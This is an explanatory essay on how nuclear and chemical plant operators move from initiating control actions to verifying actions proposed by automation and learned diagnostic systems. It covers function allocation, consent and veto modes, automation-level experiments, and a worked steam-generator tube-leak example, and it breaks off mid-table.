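# Plant operators as verifiers of machine-proposed control actions

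## How the operator's job is changing

Nuclear power stations, refineries and chemical plants contain large stores of energy or dangerous material, and a small control-room crew keeps each plant within its limits. For most of the history of these industries, the crew diagnosed disturbances and started the response itself. An operator who decides that the plant needs an action and starts it is an initiator. Computers now do part of that work. When a machine presents a diagnosis or control action for judgement (a proposal), the operator becomes a verifier, who judges whether it is right and approves, stops or reverses it.

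Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe this shift in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. Operators of the older plants learned their trade on analogue controls, and partly from the sound and vibration of the machinery. Operators of the new reactor designs will supervise automation through screens, perform few manual actions in routine running, and diagnose and manage the exceptions. Bye (2026), writing from the Halden research project in Norway, describes the same shift from manual operation to monitoring and review in *AI and Operational Boundaries*.

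### From first alarm to confirmed result

In a nuclear control room, two or more operators typically work the controls while a supervisor directs them. They see a disturbance as something out of place, such as an alarm, a drifting level, or a pump that has started without a command. Noticing it is often difficult because a single fault can set off a flood of alarms. Bye remarks that alarm flooding has troubled the process industries for decades. Operators often read the alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant.

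The crew then diagnoses the problem by looking for a cause that would explain all the readings and comparing it with others that would explain most of them. The crew uses the diagnosis to choose a written procedure, which calls for actions such as closing a valve or starting a pump. After each action, the crew confirms the result, preferably by checking a measurement that the action should have changed. For example, a flow meter shows whether water still passes through a valve, while a lamp may show only that the valve received the command to close.

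At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the sequence broke down at the first two steps. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) describes the design failures: the control room did not show how much coolant the reactor held or the position of a relief valve that had stuck, and many of its alarms were hard to tell apart. The operators failed to detect and understand that the reactor was losing coolant. Operators who misunderstand the state of the plant can do damage even when they follow procedures correctly.

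### The layers around the crew

Ordinary controllers are closest to the equipment. A controller that holds the level in a tank measures the level, subtracts it from the target, and moves a valve by an amount that depends on the size of the error, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers call this a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller. A plant has a great many of them, and they work all day without anyone's approval. They can also make faults harder to diagnose. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control.

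The protection system is independent of these controllers and has its own sensors and logic. When a quantity such as pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit, the system shuts the reactor down and, if needed, starts emergency cooling. In a common arrangement, four channels measure the same quantity and any two of them can trigger the shutdown. The crew does not approve the shutdown beforehand. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used the pressurised-water reactor to explain why. Some failures develop within seconds and without warning, so only a reliable automatic response is fast enough, whatever it costs. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Designers traditionally secure the protection system with diverse equipment, analogue back-ups and formal methods, and Bye judges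 that this layer does not seem ready for AI.

Written emergency procedures guide the crew from the shutdown to a safe state, a plant condition in which the hazard stays contained, such as shut down and cooled. In the opening steps, the crew typically confirms that the protection system worked by checking that the control rods are in, the turbine has stopped, and the safety pumps have power. The crew then answers a series of diagnostic questions to find the procedure for the particular fault.

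Verification is partly an old job. Crews have checked automatic actions after the fact for as long as reactors have had automatic shutdown. That check is fairly simple. The panel shows whether the control rods went in, and if they did not, the operators shut the reactor down by hand. An unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. Even so, the check can go wrong. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system was right to start the emergency cooling pumps, but the operators cut the flow back because they believed the system held too much water.

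When a learned system, one whose rules come from training data instead of an engineer's specification, begins to diagnose problems, it changes what the operator has to check. Protection logic only compares a few measurements with fixed limits, whereas a diagnosis uses many signals to make a claim about the cause. That claim can be false even when every part of the machine works as built, and no indicator on the panel shows whether it is true. The action that follows from the diagnosis is often selective, such as closing one valve and leaving its twin open.

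The kind of learned system makes some difference. Bye distinguishes machine-learning algorithms, which engineers can to some extent validate to give the same output for the same input, from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which can invent answers. AI engineers may speak of 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control demands failure rates of around one in a million. This gap is a strong argument against letting a language model make the final decision, but a weaker one against letting it suggest possible causes to a crew that still makes its own diagnosis. Bye leaves open whether models should be used in this second way. Repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness, since a system can give the same wrong diagnosis every time.

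### A leaking tube in generator B

The pressurised-water reactor in this example has two steam generators, A and B, each a tall vessel containing thousands of thin tubes. Hot, slightly radioactive water from the reactor runs through the tubes at roughly 150 bar, and clean water around them boils at less than half that pressure to make steam for the turbine. The tube walls transfer heat and keep radioactivity out of the clean water. If a tube leaks, reactor water flows into the clean side, and the reactor loses coolant by a route that bypasses the containment building. Plants can tolerate very small leaks for a time, but the leak in this example is large enough to force a shutdown.

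Falling pressure and level on the reactor side show that water is leaving, but not where it is going. Radioactivity in the turbine's condenser shows that the water is getting into the steam, but steam from both generators mixes there. To tell whether generator A or B is leaking, the crew needs readings specific to one generator: the radiation monitor on its steam line, a water sample, or a level that keeps rising without enough feedwater to explain it.

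To isolate B, the crew closes the valves that let steam out of it, closes smaller lines such as the drain, and stops its feedwater once water covers the tubes. The damaged tube still leaks, but the contaminated water stays trapped in B while the crew cools the reactor through A. The crew also lowers the reactor's pressure until it roughly matches the pressure in B, which leaves little pressure difference to drive the leak.

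If the leak is really in A and the crew isolates B, they close the only clean route for removing heat. Cooling continues through A, whose steam carries radioactivity to the condenser or, if the condenser is out of service, into the open air. Meanwhile, A keeps filling. If water reaches its steam line, a relief valve may open and fail to close. The crew can recover by reopening B and isolating A, but they will do it later, with more water in A, and they will first have to abandon the diagnosis they acted on.

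The initiator experiences the leak in generator B as follows (the times in both versions are illustrative). At minute 0, an alarm signals low level in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates the reactor's pressure. The operator sees that the make-up pumps are already running hard, so water is leaving faster than the controller can replace it. A broken pipe inside the containment building would explain that, but humidity there is normal. At minute 2, a radiation alarm comes in from the condenser, and she begins to suspect a leaking tube. Pressure keeps falling, and at minute 4 the protection system shuts the reactor down. The crew works through its checks. She is now controlling the feedwater to both generators by hand, and the water level in B keeps rising after she cuts its supply. A colleague reads out the steam-line monitors, which are high on B and normal on A. At minute 12, she tells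 the supervisor that the leak is in B, he agrees, and she starts to isolate it. By then she has ruled out a broken pipe, watched A behave normally for several minutes, and learned how fast B is filling, all in the course of her work and without setting out to verify any of it.

Suppose the same plant has a learned diagnostic system. In minute 5, while the operator is halfway through the checks that follow a shutdown, a message on her screen reports a tube leak in B and proposes isolating it. If the diagnosis is right, approving the proposal now isolates B seven minutes sooner, so less reactor water leaks into it. This is the best reason for having the system. But the operator sees the conclusion before the evidence. She checks the steam-line monitor on B, and the high reading seems to confirm the diagnosis. She will learn what A is doing only if she checks it too, and the message has given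 her no reason to do so.

Suppose a technician swapped the connections of the two radiation monitors after maintenance, and generator A is leaking. The machine relies on the monitors and identifies B as the leaking generator. The verifier checks the monitor for B and agrees. The initiator, feeding both generators by hand, would have run into a contradiction, because the level would be rising in A while the monitors showed radiation in B. A careful verifier can find the same contradiction, but she has to know to compare the levels and take the time to do it.

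### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge described this difficulty in general terms in 1983. Designers who regard operators as unreliable, she argued, automate as much as possible and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not think how to automate, with little support for doing them. Because automation takes away the easy parts of the job, the remaining parts become harder. Broadly, operators must check that the automation is working, and diagnose the fault and take over when it isn't.

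Operators who take over from automation need skills they no longer practise in their daily work. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. This skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process suffers too, because people recall well what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Bye, writing in 2026, worries about that next generation, who may only ever have monitored and reviewed.

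Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions, which were more useful than raw readings. This is now usually called situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. A verifier who has to respond quickly to a proposed action may not have had time to develop it, and then has to act on minimal information.

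Bainbridge also doubted that operators could monitor automation effectively. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She called checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task". If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

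Some of this is too strong for an operator who verifies proposals. Each proposal prompts her to check it, so the difficulty of watching a quiet screen for half an hour matters only when the machine misses a leak. She can also test the machine's conclusion without retracing its computation, by comparing the levels in A and B. To do this she needs time and must know which readings distinguish one generator from the other, but Bainbridge expected that kind of knowledge to fade. Bainbridge also cited an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

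Written procedures fill only part of the gap because they cannot cover every event. The plant relies on operators to notice where a procedure does not fit, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them for intelligence. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the largest investment in training. She based her argument on earlier studies of vigilance and process control and did not test a learned system. Later experiments have measured more directly the loss of skill and the way people check a machine less when it is usually right. Morrow and Hughes Green still list the same problems for new reactors, including rarely used manual skills and long quiet periods that end in a sudden increase in mental work.

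### Where AI has reached in late 2026

AI has spread quickly in US nuclear plants, mostly for work with documents. The claim that it stays away from the controls comes from an October 2026 report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length. According to IEEE Spectrum, nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have had the chance to bring AI into their operations this year, and most have done so. "Operations" here means running the business, which produces an enormous amount of paperwork. The magazine adds that the language models in two products, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) and the tools of a start-up called Nuclearn, report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". This is good evidence about the most widely offered tools but weaker evidence about AI in the plants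 as a whole, because it covers only two suppliers' language models.

Suppliers' descriptions are consistent with this. Atomic Canyon (2026), which develops NIVA, lists one assistant that answers plain-language questions with citations to source records and another that searches past operating experience by meaning as well as by keyword. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) likewise presents NIVA as a tool for navigating massive amounts of documents. Machine learning has a longer history in maintenance. In the 1990s, Halden researchers began using what would now count as machine learning to validate signals and calibrate instruments, and Bye reports that many industries, including nuclear, now use it to monitor equipment condition. The users are mainly engineers, who have time to consider the output.

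The chemical industry has gone further with learned controllers than US nuclear power has. Bye describes one that was tested on the level of a tank because a PID controller could not do the job, and that worked perfectly once trained. ENEOS Materials in Japan already uses a learned controller to run a distillation column. Nothing comparable has been reported from a US power reactor. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University have adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the country. But Purdue's is a university reactor, and automatic control, such as PID control, does not have to involve learning.

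Diagnostic AI tools are moving closer to use in the control room. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, have combined their diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI so that operators get its findings in clear language, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Argonne plans to offer PRO-AID to new reactors and is looking at old ones too, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* Atomic Canyon intends to pilot a troubleshooting guide later in 2026. Nuclearn (2026) has announced that it will build decision support for operators using data from training simulators. These are plans and research, and a supplier's announcement doesn't prove that a plant will use the product in a disturbance.

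A document tool could change its function without much change in its software. Bye defines the control loop as everything that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. A search through old event reports is outside the loop when an engineer reads the results at a desk. If the same search advises the crew during a tube leak, Bye would have regulators treat it like any other advisory system in the control room.

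## Deciding what the machine does alone, what it proposes and what people start

Whether an operator initiates an action or verifies it depends mostly on choices designers make years before the plant runs. In a step called function allocation, they decide whether people, machines, passive features or a combination will perform each function that keeps the plant safe. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 123 publications on function allocation in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us ...*. The five researchers work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose guidance on the subject still rests on research from 1983. Their review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

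Designers first ask whether a system has to be fully automatic, for example for safety, and whether it can be. The answer to both is rarely yes, so they have to divide most tasks between people and the machine. Emergency shutdown of a reactor is an exception, because simple logic can do it faster than any person. Isolating a leaking steam generator does have to be divided, because the crew has minutes to act and a machine that picks the wrong generator can do real harm.

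### Splitting a function before assigning it

The procedure starts with a list of safety functions, which define what the plant must achieve but not who achieves it. For a pressurised-water reactor, the list includes stopping the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel, keeping the fuel under water and containing the radioactivity. A tube leak threatens the last two, and isolating the wrong generator also interferes with heat removal.

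Designers then split each function into sensing, diagnosis, decision and action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed essentially this division and added that each part can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, sensors might detect a leak automatically, a machine might propose the diagnosis, a supervisor might decide what to do, and a machine might close the valves. Calling that arrangement "automated" or "manual" would omit most of what a licensing reviewer needs to know.

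Designers assign the parts only after that, and they can assign them to the reactor's physics or to passive equipment as well as to people and computers. Dickerson and colleagues distinguish inherent safety characteristics, which come from the physics of the reactor, from passive safety features, which somebody has to build. In large water-cooled reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor heats up, whatever anyone does. A passive cooling circuit uses gravity or the natural rise of warm water, and it can fail if a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position after maintenance. Assigning a function to a passive feature therefore still leaves people with work, though it moves much of that work from the control room to the maintenance crew. The Part 53 rules for advanced reactors that the NRC proposed in 2024 would have applicants allocate safety functions among people,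 computers, inherent characteristics and passive features.

Designers usually have to revise their first allocation of tasks. After making it, they add up what each person has to do at each moment of a disturbance, and they may find that three assignments, each sensible on its own, require work from the same operator in the same minute.

### The Fitts list

For a long time, designers divided the work between people and machines by asking which was better at each part. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the standard list in 1951. In their view, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what matters, reasoning inductively, and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing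 information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

Some of these entries are out of date. Nobody would now assign a person to store large amounts of information, and learned systems recognise many patterns as well as people do. The list also has a deeper fault that updating the entries would not fix, because it treats allocation as a choice between two candidates. Dickerson and colleagues take up an argument by Morrow, Xing and Hughes Green that such binary allocation cannot describe responsibilities that people and machines share and that change during an event. A computerised procedure system can collect and evaluate readings for the crew and still need the crew to oversee it. In the tube-leak example, the Fitts list might settle whether a person or a machine recognises the pattern of a leak more reliably, but it does not help decide who should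 notice that a technician has swapped the radiation monitors.

The list also assumes that designers know how well people will perform a task in a plant that does not exist yet. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote Price's 1985 warning that the necessary data "do not now exist, and they probably never will", and they think he has been right so far.

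Even so, the thinking behind the list persists. Nearly all the researchers in the NRC review who discuss how to keep people involved would leave decisions to people and give machines the routine work. Dickerson and colleagues attribute this consensus to the fact that present machines cannot develop judgement and expertise. A designer who relies on that reason will have to revisit it whenever the machines improve. It is safer to ask what happens when a particular decision is wrong, and who could still correct it.

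### Consent, veto and automatic mode

When a machine can carry out an action, designers have to decide how much say the operator has. In consent mode, the machine acts only after the operator approves. In veto mode, it acts after a set delay unless the operator stops it. In automatic mode, it acts at once and the operator checks afterwards. Consent and veto modes differ most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is busy with another alarm, since the action then goes ahead only in veto mode.

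These modes correspond to steps on published scales of automation, the best known being Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the scale to guide design. Consent mode is their level 5, veto mode is level 6, and automatic mode covers the levels above. Dickerson and colleagues report that researchers overwhelmingly recommend levels 5 and 6, under the names "management by consent" and "management by exception". They describe management by exception as the machine acting, informing the operator, and giving her a set time to intervene. On the 1978 scale, the operator has time to veto the action before it happens. A designer who uses the term should say whether the operator can intervene before or after the machine acts, since stopping a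 valve from closing is easier than undoing the effects of its closing.

Level numbers are easy to misread because they mean different things on different scales. On the 1978 scale, level 5 means approval by the operator, but *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) uses level 5 for a plant in which the machine is the sole decision-maker. On another scale drawn up for nuclear plants, operation by consent is level 3. A licence application that names the mode of each action in words avoids this confusion.

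### Choosing the mode for an action

The first factor in assigning an action is usually time. If harm would occur before a person could check the proposal, the action should be automatic, because approval would be either a formality or a dangerous delay. If the crew has minutes, designers need a time budget that compares the time available with the time a proper check takes.

Designers should also consider whether an action's effects on the plant can be reversed. An operator can reopen a steam valve on B soon after closing it, but that does not remove the water that has leaked into A in the meantime.

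Designers then weigh the harm from a wrong action against the harm from no action. A missed shutdown can damage the fuel and is far worse than an unnecessary one, so the protection system acts without approval. For isolating a generator, the two harms are closer, because B keeps filling if nobody isolates it, while a wrong isolation deprives the crew of their clean route for removing heat. Veto mode suits actions where inaction is worse than a mistake and the delay still leaves time for a real check, while consent mode suits actions where a mistake is worse.

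A rough calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Let *q* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *W* the extra harm if the machine carries out a wrong proposal, and *d* the share of wrong proposals that operators stop. Let *r* be the share of right proposals that operators refuse or fail to answer in time, *N* the harm from missing a right action, and *D* the average harm from waiting for approval of a right one. Automatic mode then causes an expected harm of *qW* per proposal. Consent mode causes *q*(1 − *d*)*W* from the errors that slip through, plus (1 − *q*)(*rN* + *D*) from right actions that the crew blocks or delays. Consent mode is better when

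*q d W* > (1 − *q*)(*rN* + *D*).

As an illustration, suppose that 5% of proposals are wrong, operators stop 60% of those, and a wrong isolation counts as 100 units of harm. The left side is then 3. Suppose also that operators fail to approve 2% of correct proposals, a missed isolation counts as 50 units, and waiting adds half a unit. The right side is then about 1.4, so consent mode is better. If the crew is so short of time that 30% of correct proposals go unanswered, the right side rises to almost 15 and automatic mode is much better. Veto mode reduces *r*, because unanswered proposals go ahead, but it reduces *d* for the same reason.

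The formula can't replace a safety analysis, because designers seldom know *q* for a new diagnostic system or *d* for the crew that will use it, and an average can hide a rare catastrophe. But it does show that requiring an operator's approval has a drawback, and is worthwhile only if she catches errors.

### Confining a learned component

A learned system needs a further safeguard because engineers cannot trace its behaviour to a specification in the usual way. Bye proposes confining the learned component to a limited set of inputs and outputs, so that engineers can test it for exactly the use they intend. He connects this with the three questions by which the NRC defines risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For a learned controller on a tank, confinement and testing deal with what can go wrong and how often, while back-up safety systems deal with the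 consequences. The plant's safety claim, which its owner has to prove to the regulator, can then rest on the conventional systems and not on the learned one.

In the tube-leak example, the diagnostic system would read a fixed list of sensors over a one-way link. It could send the screen one of four messages: no leak, leak in A, leak in B, or cannot tell. It would have no connection to the valves. When the operator approves a proposal, her command would go to conventional logic that closes a fixed set of valves and prevents one generator from being isolated if the other already is. The protection system would use its own sensors and take no input from the diagnostic system.

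With this design, the learned system cannot start an action that nobody foresaw, but it can still report a leak in B when A is leaking, since that message is on the permitted list. The protection system does not correct this mistake, because it shuts the reactor down and keeps the fuel cool without working out which generator has the leak. Designers who base their claim on conventional protection therefore have to state what that protection covers. Here it covers damage to the fuel but not a release of radioactivity through A. To guard against that release, the plant still depends on a correct diagnosis, or on the crew noticing a wrong one.

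Bye adds that a system may have links that nobody has noticed. The radiation monitors are such a link, because they feed both the machine and the operator's screen. Confining the software does not stop a technician from swapping the monitors.

Bye contrasts AI engineers' talk of 94% correct answers with nuclear failure rates of around one in a million. The claim can't rest on the learned system because a system that is right 94% of the time is wrong 60,000 times in a million. To reach one in a million, the other safeguards could let through only one in 60,000 of those errors. If an operator missed one wrong proposal in ten (an illustrative figure), six of every thousand proposals would still be wrong and reach the plant, assuming her errors were independent of the machine's.

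The two numbers are slightly different kinds of quantity, though, so a designer should check what each one counts. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so the number of errors depends on how often the system answers. A diagnostic system that judged the plant once a minute with 94% accuracy would be wrong about 86 times a day, and the crew would soon switch it off. If it answered only after a shutdown, it might make one wrong diagnosis in many years with the same accuracy.

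### Experiments with different levels

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied a task close to the running example, the control of a simulated steam generator. They used a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps an operator takes from noticing a signal to acting on it, to define several degrees of automation, then compared operators' performance at different degrees. "Consensual operation" and "high automation" gave the best combined effectiveness. This helps a designer narrow the options, but it doesn't settle whether to choose consent mode or something more automatic. A scheme can also get a good combined score by doing very well on ordinary days, even if it does badly on the rare day when something breaks.

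*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that distinguished normal operation from faults. The 16 participants were employees of the laboratory, and four had experience as process operators. They ran a simulated chemical plant with a heater tank, a storage tank and two mixing tanks, and had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. They trained for a day and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before they could continue. They then returned for four sessions, each with 20 minutes at each of four levels of automation.

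At the manual level, participants operated every pump and valve themselves. At the intermediate level, the software displayed a proposed correction when a quantity began to drift, with an estimate of the time left and buttons to confirm or disregard the proposal. Le Blanc and colleagues equate this with operation by consent, although participants could also act without a proposal. At the adaptable level, participants chose which of four sections of the plant to hand over to the software. At the automatic level, the software ran everything unless a participant took back a pump or valve.

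Each 20-minute run included two changes in customer orders and two faults, such as a pump that gradually lost flow without any explicit warning. The table gives the average number of seconds per minute that at least one quantity was out of range, so lower is better.

| Level of automation | Minute before a change in orders | Minute of the change | Minute after the change | Minute after a pump fault |
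|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

During normal operation, more automation meant better control in every column. After a pump fault, the order reversed, and participants at the automatic level spent nearly three times as long out of range as those at the manual level. The intermediate level came close to manual performance after a fault but gave only part of the benefit of automation during normal operation.

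Differences between people were larger still. After a fault, the best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range and the worst 35. Practice also helped, cutting the average after a fault from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Le Blanc and colleagues report no significance tests for these averages, and with 16 people the exact gaps deserve little weight. Their explanation, that people lose track of an automated plant, is only weakly supported by their questionnaire. Asked about recent events in the plant, participants scored 5.81 out of 6 at the manual level and 5.73 at the automatic level, a gap too small to explain much of a threefold difference in control.

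The experiment measured how well people take over when equipment or its control fails, and it included no deliberately wrong proposals for them to catch. The results therefore give a reason to prefer consent mode where operators may have to take over by hand, but they do not show that operators in consent mode notice a wrong diagnosis.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The reversal in the Idaho table is called the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). The main evidence for it is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The paper ranks the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of a step or takes on later steps such as decision and action. With more automation, people performed better in routine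 conditions and had less work, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. NASA teaches the same trade-off in its training material and adds that transparency (displays that show what the automation is doing) can soften it.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent two decades on realistic simulator studies, doubt that the effect carries over to control rooms. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students, and that one of these used military personnel working outside their expertise. They find little sign of the predicted pattern across the four. Airline pilots did better in routine flight with more automation, as the model predicts, while air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. But of the four, the meta-analysis lists performance after a failure only for the study of controllers, so its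 realistic experiments provide very little evidence for or against the predicted effect on failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator at Halden. The crews carried out realistic procedures using a computerised procedure system set to one of four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, and that the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. The statistics are in their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The gain in awareness was large but only just reached the usual threshold of significance (*p* = 0.05). However, the crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, as the lumberjack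 model predicts.

The slides also cover an experiment at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Jamieson and Skraaning note, the participants worked alone, did not have to use the procedure system and were mostly engineers. However, a later table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

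In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the experiment with licensed crews. The most important was that it tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the support system itself stops working or gives wrong advice, but in the experiment the procedure system worked throughout and a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. One would expect a working support system to help a crew with a broken valve, and more support to help more. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness questions covered which readings mattered, not what the readings were, that Jamieson and Skraaning played down the crews' own ratings, that eight crews in each condition may be too few to detect a difference, and that the experiment had no measure of routine performance.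 In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion.

Wickens and colleagues have the better argument about the valve, at least for a verifier. A verifier needs protection from a diagnostic system that confidently names the wrong generator, and the Halden crews never faced one. The meta-analysis is still a poor guide to control rooms, because most of its participants were students who had learned a laboratory task. No experiment in this dispute gave licensed crews wrong proposals at several degrees of automation. Until one does, a cautious designer should assume that crews will handle the machine's errors worse as it takes over more of the diagnosis and decision. The designer should also test broken equipment and wrong advice separately.

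### Whether levels are worth keeping

The disagreement about failures is part of a wider one about levels of automation as a design tool. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop the levels, opened a journal's special issue with a critical look at the idea. He conceded that experiments on levels often produce conflicting results. He proposed, there and again in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), that researchers describe in more detail how people respond to each level, so that designers can build finer frameworks. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that adjusting the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns.

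Jamieson and Skraaning would consider dropping levels of automation altogether. They report that Kaber keeps the levels for convenience and for lack of anything better, and they find neither reason persuasive. They cite several airlines that based policies on a strict hierarchy of levels, then abandoned those policies because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations. At a workshop on oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful.

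Jamieson and Skraaning's strongest evidence comes from their attempt to measure levels of automation in a nuclear simulator. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting and timing the activity of controllers, protections and automatic programs, and subtracting manual work. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any classification. This is a good reason not to describe a whole plant by one number, but a much weaker reason not to state the mode of a single action, because anybody can check in the software's specification whether it needs approval before moving a valve.

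### Changing the allocation during an event

Designers can also let the division of work change while the plant runs, with the machine taking over tasks when the crew is overloaded and returning them when the workload falls. Of the 123 publications in the NRC review, 111 discuss ways to keep people involved, and Dickerson and colleagues report that all of these favour a changing allocation over a fixed one, usually with the operator in charge of the changes. The Idaho results are less encouraging. When participants could choose what to delegate, they did well in ordinary running but spent 11.9 seconds out of range after a fault, against 7.0 at the intermediate level. An earlier run with 101 students found no difference between the two arrangements.

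Every change in allocation also requires a handover between the machine and the operator. Mascherona and colleagues regard a botched handover as the main hazard of automation in small reactors. The machine may ask for help too late, or the operator may take over before she understands the state of the plant. They cite Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, where a transfer of control rods from automatic to manual was not properly completed and reactor power rose quickly within about 40 seconds. For a disturbance as short as a tube leak, a fixed allocation has the advantage that the crew can learn it in training. The operator should still be able to take back manual control of any valve.

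### Dividing up the tube leak

Dickerson and colleagues use a ruptured steam generator tube as an example. The protection system shuts the reactor down, with the operator as back-up. The operator follows a procedure to isolate the generator, though they suggest automation could take over those steps while the operator concentrates on decisions. Natural circulation moves water over the fuel. The allocation below follows theirs in outline but gives each action a mode. It is illustrative, and a real plant would have to justify every row. Blowdown is a small flow of water that plants draw off from a steam generator to keep it clean.

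| Part of the response | Who or what does it | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the reactor down when pressure falls too far | Protection system; the crew checks, and shuts down by hand if it fails | Automatic | Seconds matter, and an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money |
| Sense levels, feedwater flow and radiation in A and B | Instruments and displays | Automatic | The crew cannot collect the readings fast enough by hand |
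| Diagnose which generator is leaking | Learned system proposes; an operator makes her own diagnosis from readings of A and B | Proposal only | The diagnosis can be wrong when every part works as built |
| Decide to isolate B | Supervisor, on the operator's advice | Consent | The crew has minutes, and a mistake closes the clean cooling route |
| Close B's steam valves and stop its feedwater once water covers the tubes | Conventional logic, after approval | Consent | The steps are fixed, and logic does not skip one under pressure |
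| Close B's blowdown line | Conventional logic, after a delay of one minute | Veto | A mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse |
| Carry heat from the fuel to the steam generators | Coolant pumps, or natural circulation if they stop | No approval needed | The crew only has to confirm that water is flowing |
| Cool the reactor through A and lower its pressure | Operator starts and sets the rate; controllers hold it | People start | The right rate depends on how the plant responds |
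| Reopen B and isolate A if the diagnosis was wrong | Crew, by hand | People start | The machine has just misread the plant |

Most of the risk is in the diagnosis row. If the operator looks only at the readings for B, she repeats the machine's work using the same evidence, and the supervisor's consent adds little. Designers can easily leave out the last row because it applies only when the machine and the crew have both been wrong. It requires valves that the crew can operate without the diagnostic system, and a procedure that does not begin by using that system to identify the leaking generator.

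## Verifying actions that bring the plant to a safe state

A safe-state action brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there. Examples include shutting down the reactor, isolating a leaking steam generator, and pumping in emergency cooling water. An operator who verifies such an action has to determine whether the plant needed it, whether the equipment responded, and whether the plant is now safe. Each question needs its own evidence, because the answers can differ.

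If the machine isolates generator B when the leak is in A, every valve on B may close as commanded, but the action was unnecessary and the plant is now less safe. After an unnecessary shutdown, by contrast, the rods are in and the plant is safe. The table lists evidence that a crew could use to verify three actions.

| Action | Did the plant need it? | Did the equipment respond? | Is the plant now safe? |
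|---|---|---|---|
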